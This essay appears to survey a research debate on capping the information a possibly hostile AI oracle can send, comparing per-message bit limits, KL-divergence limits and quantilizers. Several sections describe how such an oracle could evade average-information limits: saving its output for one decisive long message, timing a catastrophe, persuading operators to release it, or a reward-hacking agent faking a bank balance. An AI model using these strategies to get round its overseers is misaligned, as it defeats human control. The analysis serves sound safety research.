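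Gwern's case that a single bit can be dangerous is strongest when failure is common but not universal. If a random plan fails with probability p, a malicious oracle that picks the worse of two random plans raises the risk by p × (1 - p). This increase peaks at 25 percentage points, when p is 50%. If 99% of plans fail anyway, the oracle's choice adds only about one point. So if practically every plan is insecure unless somebody works hard to secure it, as Gwern's most sweeping remarks suggest, a malicious oracle can add little risk. Limiting its output further would also help little until the operators made the plans safer.

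In the example, the operators could specify the secure component before asking for a plan, so that the oracle doesn't make that decision. A commenter suggested that operators could similarly require software to follow arbitrary conventions, such as where in the code to declare variables, and change them at random. A malicious author would then have fewer ways to hide something. This approach works only for choices that the operators think to restrict.

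Another suggestion was to have AI systems rewrite old software and redesign chips until neither had any known faults, with formal proofs that the software was correct. The same commenter asked how anyone could prove that the AI tools hadn't inserted backdoors. Such a project might lower the baseline probability for later questions, but people would first have to accept far more than a few bits from the systems they distrust.

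### Tasks that need dangerous tools

Better security can reduce the risk of a careless leak, but some tasks are dangerous even when done carefully. This was the objection of the commenter who thought that acts large enough to decide the world's future usually involve technology that could itself take over the world. AI safety researchers call such an act "pivotal" if it decisively improves the world's prospects, for example by stopping everyone from building dangerous AI.

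Suppose half of the plans that would accomplish such an act rely on a technology of this kind, and people lose control of it one time in five. A random one of these plans then leads to catastrophe 10% of the time. If a hostile oracle can foresee which plans would end in catastrophe, it has a 19% chance of causing one when it chooses between two plans, and a 57% chance when it chooses among eight. Making the random test stricter until only one answer remains brings the risk back to 10%, but no lower.

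Fischer agrees that letting the oracle out of its box is a useful intermediate step for many ambitious goals, so an acceptable plan might include this step even if nobody chose the plan for that reason. He replies that it is "overwhelmingly important" to avoid using his method for goals where a large share of the acceptable answers involve such steps. He thinks this limitation applies to all forms of soft optimization, which look for an answer that is good enough instead of the best one. Taylor's quantilizer is another example.

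The commenter who raised the objection thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks, provided the operators also had strict computer and physical security. The commenter who favoured formally verified proofs pointed out that producing them is not a pivotal act. Lucius asked whether there were any problems whose solutions would be easy for a computer to check and important enough to save the world. He thought research leading to enhanced human brains might qualify, though he had doubts. Fischer replied that any program could serve as the check, even a slow one such as a large language model, so a formal proof isn't required.

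A powerful tool can also be harmless to its designer and dangerous to the people who receive it. One commenter imagined giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity, or giving the Wright brothers a modern helicopter, which they would crash. The commenter hoped that people could avoid such harm by understanding the proposed solution technically, as long as nobody had designed it to harm them. Under a tight bit budget, they would have to work out most of the technical details themselves, because an explanation from the oracle would use up the budget within a few words.

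Dividing an ambitious task into small questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Each answer may be harmless, but the bits add up over the series, and the finished project may still be the dangerous technology. The baseline for the whole series is the probability of catastrophe when people assemble random acceptable answers into a working result. If the result is powerful enough, that probability may be no lower than for a single plan.

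### Any of many disasters

In a discussion of the theorem that steering cannot grow with distance, a commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then transforms every aspect of the world. Like the short order that starts a war, this is consistent with the theorem, because somebody could have produced the same lines by chance.

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who had posted the proof, agreed, but pointed out that the sender could not choose the new AI's goal without sending additional bits. Without them, the sender could only steer the world toward an outcome that was already likely once such an AI existed.

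Wentworth's reply shows how a limit on bits can protect against a sender with a specific aim, but the limit protects much less against disaster in general. Suppose the code could start an AI with any one of 1,024 equally likely goals, 900 of which would be disastrous. Choosing one particular goal takes ten bits on top of those needed to start the AI. Ensuring that the goal is one of the 900 disastrous ones takes only log2(1,024/900), or about 0.2, extra bits.

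The probabilities of different kinds of disaster add up in the same way. If there are 1,000 mutually exclusive ways for the world to go disastrously wrong, each with a one in 10,000 chance under random messages, the chance that one of them happens is 10%. Bringing about a particular disaster with certainty would take at least 13.3 bits, but the break-even budget for disaster of any kind is 3.3 bits. The smaller budget applies if the oracle's objective doesn't favor any one disaster over the others.

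Many hostile systems would care which catastrophe they caused. An oracle whose goal is to run the world itself gains nothing by releasing a rival with a random goal, and a nuclear war that destroys the factories would not help an oracle whose goal is to make paperclips. But many different outputs may still serve such an oracle, because there can be many ways to get out of the box. Here p depends on how many of the possible outputs would lead to the oracle's release. If one in 1,024 would, the break-even budget is ten bits, and if 100 in 1,024 would, it is 3.4 bits.

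*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions role-playing games in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. The person playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often, which suggests that persuasive messages are not astronomically rare among those a determined person would write. But these players had whole conversations to make their case, so their success is little evidence of how persuasive a yes or no, or a name from a list, could be.

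The code example has a similar weakness. If the few lines contain 100 bits of information and only one version works, a random string has a 2^-100 chance of starting the AI. That may be large compared with the chance of a superintelligent AI assembling itself from nothing, but it is far too small for a handful of bits to make the catastrophe likely. Short answers become dangerous if somebody has already written the code and asks the oracle whether to run it.

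### Passwords and switches

In another of Wentworth's examples, a small amount of information appears to have enormous power. He had asked whether a system that observes some number of extra bits about its surroundings can gain at most that many bits of control over them. He measured control by how much an observer of the outcome could learn about the system's randomly assigned goal.

In the simplest case, one bit of observation provides one bit of control. A coin shows 0 or 1, the system chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. A system that cannot see the coin has no control, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the system chooses. If it can see the coin, it can always determine the outcome.

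Wentworth then found an exception. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender provides a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2^-50, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password can use the full million bits. Observing 50 bits has multiplied the sender's control by about 2^50. Similarly, a stolen bank password of a few characters can give a thief control over a large sum of money.

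The example is consistent with the per-message limit, which counts the bits a system sends, not the bits it knows. The proof already allows the system to know every password in the world. To use the million-bit channel, the system must send both the password and the message, or 1,000,050 bits. A random string of that length would match both with probability 2^-1,000,050, so making the match certain raises its probability by exactly the factor the theorem permits. An oracle limited to ten bits can supply ten bits of the password, but the other forty must match by chance, so the channel opens with probability 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

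The result changes if an official already knows the password and asks the oracle whether to open the channel. A random yes or no would open the channel half the time, so the oracle can open it with certainty using one bit. The official's knowledge has increased p from 2^-50 to 1/2, but the oracle's one bit can still only double p.

A switch works the same way. Pressing a button might open 100 doors at once, but someone who chose at random whether to press it would open them half the time. Most of the work was done earlier, when somebody built the mechanism and connected the doors to it. This gives the moderate view some support, because people have built many powerful mechanisms and often ask for advice about using them. But the baseline probability of catastrophe is moderate only if some of these mechanisms can cause one and the people in charge of them are ready to act on a short answer.

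### Sneezes and hurricanes

Even without such a mechanism, a small disturbance can have large effects. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they determine where storms go. A commenter on *how to safely use an optimizer* suggested that, depending on exactly how chaos and quantum randomness work, even one bit from a malicious superintelligence could substantially increase the chance of doom.

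Suppose a yes and a no from the oracle lead to two completely different futures, each with an independent probability p of catastrophe. An oracle that could forecast both perfectly would cause catastrophe whenever at least one of them contained it. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 - (1 - p)^2, the same as for a choice between two random answers. A baseline of 10% becomes 19%, and a baseline of one in a million becomes about two in a million. One bit may decide who is born and which cities flood, but it can at most double the probability of catastrophe.

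Chaos does help the oracle get close to the ceiling. If the answer made no difference to the future, the probability of catastrophe would stay at p, but an oracle choosing between two independent futures can raise it to almost exactly 2p when p is small. With 20 bits and a baseline of one in a million, an oracle that could forecast all 1,048,576 futures would find a catastrophe in at least one of them about 65% of the time. These figures require perfect forecasts. If quantum events settle the outcome after the oracle has answered, the oracle cannot predict which answer is worse, and the probability falls back toward p.

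Yudkowsky made a related point in an older discussion of Armstrong's proposal to penalize an AI for its impact on the world. In his example, an operator asks an oracle whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. The oracle says yes, and seeing the word makes the operator sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes that it has changed the world, so it breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

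Another participant replied that the sneeze would not change the probability of a hurricane. He proposed a model in which a million small events, including the sneeze, each have the value 0 or 1, and a hurricane occurs if their sum is odd. Changing any one event changes the outcome. But if even one of the other events is completely random, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

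A forecaster would need extraordinarily precise knowledge to exploit such a system. If it is wrong about each of n other events with probability e, independently, it predicts the hurricane correctly with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 - 2e)^n

If the forecaster predicts each of 1,000 other events with 99% accuracy, its advantage over a coin toss is less than one in a billion. If it knows all of them perfectly, it can decide whether the hurricane happens, because yes and no lead to opposite outcomes. One bit then raises the probability from 50% to 100%, which is again the most that the per-message limit allows.

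A participant called Wedrifid objected that the background probability exists only because people don't know what will happen. In a world governed by physics, the hurricane either follows the sneeze or doesn't, however hard it is to predict. The disagreement matters for Armstrong's penalty, which depends on how the AI measures its own impact. It doesn't affect the per-message limit, because the proof of that limit already allows for an oracle that knows the complete state of the world.

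Wedrifid also offered an example that doesn't depend on the weather, in which the oracle is asked about a program that stops only if a certain theorem is true. The oracle knows that the theorem will lead to a discovery in physics and then to a new source of energy, and it can predict roughly how people will use that source. Refusing to answer might reveal even more, because it would show the operators that the question was important. Yudkowsky thought this made the point well.

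A malicious oracle could exploit this route more easily than the weather, because it could predict people's reactions by understanding them, without tracking every molecule of air. It could therefore more realistically approach the ceiling on risk, but for a yes-or-no answer that ceiling is still 2p. If random answers to the question would lead to catastrophe one time in a million, even an oracle that foresaw every discovery could raise the risk only to two in a million.

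## The view that limits on average information fail even when the baseline is tiny

A yes-or-no answer cannot raise the risk of catastrophe above twice its baseline probability, because no single answer can carry more than one bit. Researchers often instead limit the average amount of information a system uses or sends, which allows some messages to exceed the limit as long as others stay below it. A hostile system can therefore behave harmlessly most of the time and exceed the limit on a few decisive occasions, and a tiny baseline does little to stop it. With an average limit of one bit, the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe can rise to almost 7%.

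### What a controller gains by looking

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes each value x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = sum of P(x) × log2(1/P(x))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, a random five-bit string has five bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Mutual information, written I(X;C), measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows C. If X is a random five-bit string and C is its first four bits, knowing C leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is four bits.

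Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used these quantities to work out how much a controller gains by observing the thing it controls. An open-loop controller acts without looking, while a closed-loop controller adjusts its action to what it sees. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare the open-loop kind to a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the state of the car. If X is the initial state and C is the controller's action, their theorem is

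closed-loop entropy reduction ≤ best open-loop entropy reduction + I(X;C)

Each bit of observation therefore provides at most one extra bit of order.

*Proof Explained*, a post about the theorem, gives a short proof. Whenever a closed-loop controller takes a particular action, it does just what an open-loop controller that always takes that action would do, so on those occasions it cannot reduce entropy by more than the best open-loop controller could. This holds for every action, and so for the average over actions. But knowing the action reveals something about the initial state, so the average starting entropy given the action is lower than H(X) by exactly I(X;C). Measuring the reduction from H(X) instead adds at most that amount. Because the starting distribution can differ for each action, the open-loop term has to be the largest reduction an open-loop controller can achieve from any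 starting distribution.

The post illustrates the theorem with a guessing game. A computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters another. If the two match, the result is 00000, and otherwise the result is the computer's string. A player who cannot see the string can reduce the entropy by at most one bit, even from the most favourable starting distribution. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses the fifth reduces it from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. The theorem implies that this player had at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually had four, so the theorem's lower bound can be far below the true amount.

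### Entropy and rare outcomes

The theorem limits how predictable a controller can make the world, but not tail steering, which means raising the probability of one rare outcome, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution.

Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a catastrophe happens. At a probability of 0.1%, the entropy is 0.011 bits, because the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen. If a hostile system raises the probability to 50%, the entropy rises to one bit. A limit on entropy reduction doesn't restrain the system, because it has made the outcome less predictable. At 99.9%, the entropy is 0.011 bits again. Even making the catastrophe certain would reduce the entropy by only 0.011 bits, although it would take ten bits under the per-message limit.

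Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, not on which one is bad. Describing the world in more detail would not help, since catastrophic futures can be as varied as safe ones. Touchette and Lloyd themselves note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

A system can also do harm without using any information about the world. Suppose an oracle answers every question with the same message, which is harmful whenever anyone reads it. Its output never varies, so its mutual information with the state of the world is zero, and a limit on mutual information would not restrict it. Touchette and Lloyd prove that an open-loop controller can always achieve its best entropy reduction by taking the same action every time. The per-message limit would restrict this oracle because it compares the oracle with random messages. If the harmful message is one of 1,024, sending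 it every time takes ten bits.

### How much catastrophe fits into one bit of KL divergence

A limit on KL divergence also compares the system with a reference, so it constrains even an oracle that always sends the same harmful message. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes running a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker model that its operators trust. A rule blends the two models' probabilities for each piece of text so the result stays within a set KL divergence of the trusted model. By the data-processing inequality, the eventual outcomes cannot diverge by more than the messages do.

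To see what this allows, sort all outcomes into catastrophe and no catastrophe, which cannot increase the divergence. Let p be the probability of catastrophe under the trusted model and q the probability under the blend. If the budget is k bits, then

q × log2(q/p) + (1 - q) × log2((1 - q)/(1 - p)) ≤ k

Splitting up the logarithms turns the left side into

q × log2(1/p) + (1 - q) × log2(1/(1 - p)) - H(q)

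where H(q) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and H(q) is never more than one bit. Dropping the first and replacing the second with 1 leaves q × log2(1/p) - 1 ≤ k, or

q ≤ (k + 1) / log2(1/p)

The per-message ceiling, 2^k × p, is proportional to p, whereas this formula contains only the logarithm of p. If security measures make the baseline a million times smaller, the per-message ceiling shrinks by the same factor, but the denominator of this formula grows by only 20.

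The table gives the highest possible probability of catastrophe for a budget of one bit. The last column contains exact solutions to the original inequality, which are slightly lower than the figures from the simplified formula.

| Baseline probability p | Per-message limit of 1 bit | KL limit of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
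| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 4.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | 3.0% |

A system that can foresee which messages lead to catastrophe can reach the figures in the last column. At a baseline of one in a million, it chooses such a message 6.8% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the trusted model.

A commenter on the post illustrated the problem with the example of a trusted model that has a one in a trillion chance of stabbing someone. The penalty for making the stabbing certain is the base-2 logarithm of a trillion, which is only about 40 bits. If the system stabs someone on one occasion in 40, the average penalty is less than one bit. The post acknowledges that its bounds on catastrophe are very weak, and that security measures that work against the weaker model might fail against the stronger one.

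A KL limit can still protect people if the budget is small enough. Suppose the baseline probability of catastrophe is one in a million and the tolerated risk is one in 10,000. A per-message limit of 6.6 bits keeps the risk to that level, but a KL limit would have to be about 0.0005 bits to do the same. With a KL budget of one bit, the baseline would have to be about 10^-3,015 to keep the risk at one in 10,000.

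### Theorems about reaching a goal

Other theorems replace entropy with progress toward a chosen result, which is closer to what a hostile system does. The do-divergence theorem compares a system that chooses its action A after making an observation O with one that draws from the same mix of actions without observing O. The KL divergence between the first system's outcomes and the second's is at most I(A;O).

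The proof works like the one for the data-processing inequality. The two cases differ only in the link between what the system sees and what it does, and the mutual information measures that link. Maxwell's demon, for example, is an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. It can gather n molecules on one side of a container only if its actions carry at least n bits of information about where the molecules are.

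The theorem is about goals, but it still limits an average. Suppose a lock has a random 20-bit code, so a blind guess opens it about one time in a million. A system that sees the code and always enters it uses 20 bits. If it enters the code only about 6.8% of the time and guesses at random otherwise, its actions carry about one bit on average, so it can stay within a one-bit limit while opening the lock about 70,000 times as often as a blind guesser.

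The baseline in this theorem also depends on the system's usual behavior. An oracle that always sends the same harmful message behaves identically with and without observation, so the divergence is zero even if catastrophe is certain.

A goal-directed version of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, from August 2026, defines a goal as a desired distribution of outcomes and scores a system by the KL divergence from that goal to the outcomes it produces. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the task is to go out dressed for the weather. Without information, the best policy is to toss a coin, which works half the time. A policy that works 99% of the time must therefore carry information about the weather. The entropy theorem does not show this, because staying at home every day would make the outcome perfectly predictable without any information.

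Under the goal-directed theorem, a system that reaches its goal perfectly needs at least as many bits of information as separate the best uninformed policy from the goal. When the goal is certain catastrophe, this is at least log2(1/p) bits, the break-even budget, where p is now the highest probability of catastrophe that an uninformed policy can achieve. When the system reaches its goal imperfectly, the theorem includes a correction term, which can be large. In the lock example, one bit of information raises the probability of success from one in a million to 6.8%, which improves the score by 16 bits, so the correction must account for at least 15 of them.

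Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, proves a result for a general cost instead of entropy. Observation can reduce the expected cost below that of the best open-loop strategy by no more than some non-decreasing function of the mutual information. In his simplest example, a controller tries to push a number toward zero after a noisy measurement, and each bit can at most halve the typical error. But the function is just the largest improvement any strategy can make with that much information, so someone has to calculate it for each system. For the 20-bit lock, the largest improvement with one bit is already 6.8 percentage points.

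Bania also calls the multi-step version of the Touchette-Lloyd bound "very weak". It leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and some strategies may violate it. This gap is serious for an oracle that answers many questions in sequence and can remember what it has learned.

### Saving up for one occasion

A hostile system can also save its output for the occasion when it will matter most. Suppose an oracle stays silent in 999 cases out of 1,000 and sends a 1,000-bit message in the thousandth. The long messages contribute one bit to the average, and the uncertainty about when one will come adds another 0.011 bits. An auditor who measured the average would find about one bit per case.

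A 1,000-bit message is about 200 words of English, which is enough for detailed instructions or a plea to a particular reader. If the oracle can recognize the one situation in 1,000 where such a message would cause a catastrophe, a limit on average information doesn't stop it. Counting the possible messages would reveal the danger before the oracle had sent anything, because an oracle that may send any 1,000-bit message has a budget of at least 1,000 bits on every occasion.

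Bits also add up under a per-message limit, but the oracle would have to spread its plan over hundreds of answers, and the operators could stop at any point.

Computer security researchers met the same difficulty when measuring information leaks. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith argued that the measures most of them used, Shannon entropy and mutual information, gave poor guarantees against an eavesdropper who has one attempt to guess a secret. His main evidence was a pair of short programs.

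Suppose three programs each read a secret of 80 random bits. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 11 bits. The first leaks slightly less Shannon information than the second, but it reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. The third prints everything except the last three bits, which gives an eavesdropper the same chance of guessing the whole secret as the first program does.

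| What the program prints | Average leak (Shannon) | Chance of guessing the secret | Leak by Smith's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole secret if its last 3 bits are zero, otherwise 1 | 10.2 bits | 12.5% | 77 bits |
| Last 11 bits | 11 bits | 1 in 2^69 | 11 bits |
| All except the last 3 bits | 77 bits | 12.5% | 77 bits |

Smith's alternative measure, based on min-entropy, uses only the probability of the best single guess. When the program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, the leak by this measure equals Mestel's maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The first program has about 2^77 possible outputs, so seeing the output multiplies the chance of guessing the secret in one try by that number, from 2^-80 to about one eighth. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) builds on Smith's approach with formal proofs about programs, and also covers attackers with aims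 other than guessing a secret in one try.

The averages do provide some guarantee through the Fano inequality, but it is often weak. For a program that reveals five bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality guarantees that the eavesdropper will guess wrong at least 81% of the time, while the real figure is above 99.9999%. Nobody can strengthen the inequality much in general, because the eavesdropper in Smith's first program succeeds about as often as it allows.

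According to Smith, whether the first or the third program is more dangerous depends on what happens after a wrong guess. An eavesdropper who may guess several times would prefer the third, which always narrows the secret down to eight possibilities. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be more dangerous, because the eavesdropper knows when the program has printed the secret and can wait until then. A hostile oracle that fears discovery can similarly keep quiet until it expects to succeed.

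### Rare extremes without a hostile system

Ordinary training can favour the same pattern of rare, extreme actions. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to earn high predicted ratings. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, called the base model.

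Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when this penalty is enough in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the predicted reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the base model.

Suppose, for example, that the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t^2, so rewards above a million occur one time in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 10,000 adds about 100 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0025 bits. Rewards above a billion occur one time in 10^18. Raising their probability to one in ten million also adds about 100, but the KL divergence is less than four millionths of a bit, and it keeps shrinking as the same gain comes from more extreme rewards.

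Light-tailed rewards prevent this. If rewards follow a normal distribution, even a one-in-a-trillion reward is only about seven standard deviations above the mean, so making it slightly more common adds almost nothing to the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true usefulness are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful. They think the independence assumption is probably false in practice.

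They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for one set of random inputs was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found no input worth exploiting. A policy that used the best input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the measurements are mainly of historical interest.

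The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same results, predicts heavier tails when rewards depend on real-world events. For example, an autonomous agent that maximizes its expected wealth might do best with a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show an enormous balance. It would behave exactly like the base model most of the time, so observers could have trouble telling the two apart.

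A commenter objected that rewards large enough to change what a model learns would stand out as outliers during training. The post's author called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods that would be harder to inspect. The author also distinguished these failures from a deliberate coup because they require no hidden goal. The probability of an extreme action in these failures depends on the reward, whereas an AI planning a coup would act when it was most likely to succeed.

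Another commenter pointed to a proposal to limit changes in the situations an agent reaches, instead of changes in its actions. This catches small changes in behaviour that lead to very different situations. But Kwa and colleagues argue that the weakness remains if designers measure the change by KL divergence.

### Capping every message, and what it costs

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping the factor by which training can multiply the probability of any action, as quantilizers already do. If the cap is small, a very rare action stays rare however large its reward. The post also suggests keeping the reward within fixed bounds, such as 0 and 1. This prevents a few enormous rewards from dominating the average, but it would not restrain a system whose own goal is the catastrophe.

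The cap has to apply to the whole reply. If it instead lets each token become up to twice as probable, a 100-token reply can become 2^100 times as probable, which is equivalent to a limit of 100 bits.

The commenter with the stabbing example proposed another rule for *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*. The unknown model could choose only among the trusted model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%. The commenter believed that this would rule out any deadly action to which the trusted model gave a probability of no more than 1%. It does so only if the deadly action is less likely than nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose the trusted model chooses among 200 actions with equal probability and one of them is deadly. The rule removes only four actions, so the deadly one will probably remain, and the unknown model can take it every time. Capping each action at twice the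 probability the trusted model gives it would hold the deadly one to 1%.

Any such cap also limits good answers. Suppose a trusted adviser would find the right answer to a hard problem one time in 1,000. With a per-message limit of three bits, an honest oracle can raise this to at most 0.8%, while a KL limit of three bits would allow about 40%. The same bounds apply to good and bad outcomes, so a limit that keeps a rare disaster improbable also keeps an equally rare cure improbable.

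A cap on every message also excludes some harmless systems that send long messages but only rarely. A warning system might send nothing for months and then send a full page on which part of a dam was about to fail. Its average output would be tiny, but a per-message limit would have to either allow a full page every day or cut the warning to a few bits.

Operators can lose further useful answers by counting bits too strictly. Smith compares finding a password by asking whether it is a particular string with finding it by asking whether it comes after that string in sorted order. If the questioner stops at the first yes, twenty questions of the first kind have only 21 possible combinations of answers, or about 4.4 bits. Twenty of the second kind can have over a million. Operators who count one bit per question, because each has two possible answers, would use up 20 bits either way.

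How much value Armstrong's funder loses by limiting the oracle depends on how unequal the million available projects are. With a baseline of one in a million and a tolerated risk of one in 10,000, the oracle may choose from only 100 projects, which the funder could select at random. If the projects' value follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million, so the funder loses about half of the possible gain. But if the chance that a project is worth more than t is 1/t^2, the best of 100 is typically worth around 10 and the best of a million around 1,000, so the funder loses about 99% of the value.

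## Which baseline the limit multiplies

Every calculation so far starts from a value of p, but people in the dispute often use different baselines for it. Gwern counts the plans that ordinary people would carry out, and Fischer counts random answers that meet a standard. Marklund and colleagues look at random policies and at how well things go before anyone deploys an AI. All of them could be right about their own number, but the factor of 2^k applies to only some of these numbers.

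Suppose an AI watches for incoming missiles and can send an officer either "attack" or "no attack". Without the AI, there is a one in a million chance of a mistaken nuclear launch. With the AI, the officer launches half the time after reading "attack" and almost never after reading "no attack".

### The world without the AI

If the messages are random, half of them read "attack", and the probability of a mistaken launch is 25%. A hostile AI always sends "attack", which raises the probability to 50%. With one bit, it has doubled the random-message baseline, exactly as much as the per-message limit allows. But the probability is now 500,000 times as high as it would be without the AI, an increase equivalent to about 19 bits.

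The proof of the limit compares two sources of messages that reach the same readers. Installing the alarm changes the readers, because an officer is now waiting for a message and prepared to act on it. This change alone raises the probability from one in a million to 25%, even if the messages are random, which accounts for about 18 of the 19 bits. The AI's choice of message accounts for the last bit. In the discussion of Wentworth's proof that steering cannot grow with distance, a commenter raised a general version of this difficulty, that an action might change the inner workings of another agent.

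A safety argument needs a maximum for p, but the no-AI probability gives only a minimum. If "no attack" leaves the officer behaving as if there were no alarm, a launch is at least half as likely with random messages as with no alarm.

A real alarm came close to this on 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because the system was new, five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and ground radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Sunlight on clouds could not have helped to start a nuclear war before the Soviet Union connected those satellites to its military command. Petrov's job was to report attacks, and others decided whether to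 launch, so we can't tell from his case how often a warning would have led to a launch. The figure of one half in the example is invented.

The probability of a catastrophe without the AI, which historians and forecasters can estimate, is the right number for deciding whether to install the channel at all. Marklund and colleagues make a similar comparison when they set their threshold for catastrophe no higher than the value the designer could expect before deployment. But it is the wrong number to put into the formula, because a small risk before deployment doesn't show that a few bits are safe afterwards.

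### Random messages

The factor of 2^k holds when the reference distribution is uniform over the allowed messages, but calculating p requires knowing how people will react to each message. The operators of an alarm with two messages might learn this by watching officers in realistic drills, but nobody can watch what happens after each of a million possible projects.

The value of p also depends on which messages the designers put on the list. Suppose they replace the two messages with 1,024, of which one is "attack" and the others are harmless weather reports. The random-message baseline falls from 25% to about 0.05%, but the AI can now send ten bits instead of one, so the ceiling is still 50%. For a uniform reference, the ceiling is the sum of the probabilities that each message would cause a catastrophe. Adding harmless messages doesn't change that sum, because it lowers p and raises 2^k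 by the same factor. Two people could therefore quote very different baselines for equally safe alarms.

One commenter on Wentworth's proof doubted that random outputs were a sensible reference, since no online game presses random keys when a player walks away. But an idle player never presses a key, so with that reference the KL divergence of any other input is infinite. The alarm has the same problem if the reference is an AI that always sends "no attack".

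The commenter gave another example in which the divergence has little to do with the size of the visible effect. A program receives a random English word and replaces it with the character "0", and a second program compresses the result. The compressed file is only a few bytes shorter than it would have been without the replacement, but its KL divergence from the usual output is infinite, because "0" isn't an English word and its compressed version would never have appeared.

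With random inputs the bound is finite, but the commenter found it trivial because, if every possible output already had some chance of occurring, whatever the chosen output causes must have had at least that chance. This is a fair description of the proof, but the bound is still useful for short lists, since a ceiling of two in a million is informative even if it is easy to derive.

Another participant replied that the reference should generally be whatever would happen without the optimizer. That participant thought that explaining where this distribution comes from was outside the scope of Wentworth's work, as is explaining where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from, and Wentworth agreed. He had mentioned several possible references, including a randomly initialized neural network and the first outputs that a search process tries. Another suggestion was a player acting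 on instinct, who could be modeled using statistics on which keys players tend to press after which others. Such a player gives most inputs some probability, so the divergence stays finite, and the baseline describes something that could happen.

### A trusted adviser

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction f of a base distribution. That distribution can be of this more realistic kind, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The expected harm is then at most 1/f times that of the person's own choices. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy achieves more while keeping the expected harm within this bound.

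If the adviser's answers cause a catastrophe one time in a million and f is one in 1,000, the quantilizer's answers cause a catastrophe at most one time in 1,000. A hostile ranking can reach this limit by placing every dangerous answer at the top. The dangerous answers make up a millionth of the base distribution, so they make up a thousandth of the top-ranked thousandth.

One critic argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as an AI with a limited output. In a long list of random strategies drawn from the base distribution, about one in 1,000 will belong to the best thousandth. The first of these will usually appear within the first few thousand entries, so identifying it by its position takes little more than ten bits. An AI limited to roughly that many bits can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. The critic considered this a failure, because MIRI was already dissatisfied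 with restricting an AI's output. But the equivalence is useful for an oracle. Operators who want a ten-bit limit could collect 1,000 answers from a trusted adviser and let the oracle choose one. The risk would be at most 1,000 times the adviser's, even if nobody knew how likely the adviser was to give any particular answer.

All of this assumes that the base distribution rarely does serious harm. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides an action's reward into a stated part and a hidden part that the designer forgot to mention. Demonstrations are an adequate base distribution if their hidden losses are small on average. Carey writes in *when to use quantilization* that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but can be expected to mention mistakes they often make themselves.

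An average can look safe because large hidden gains offset large hidden losses. Suppose an adviser's answers cause a hidden loss of 100 one time in 1,000 and a hidden gain of 100 equally often. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that keeps the best thousandth of answers could select only those that cause losses. Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on hidden gains. Without any limits on hidden gains and losses, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. The probability of catastrophe, p, avoids this problem because it cannot be negative, but estimating p requires counting the disasters themselves.

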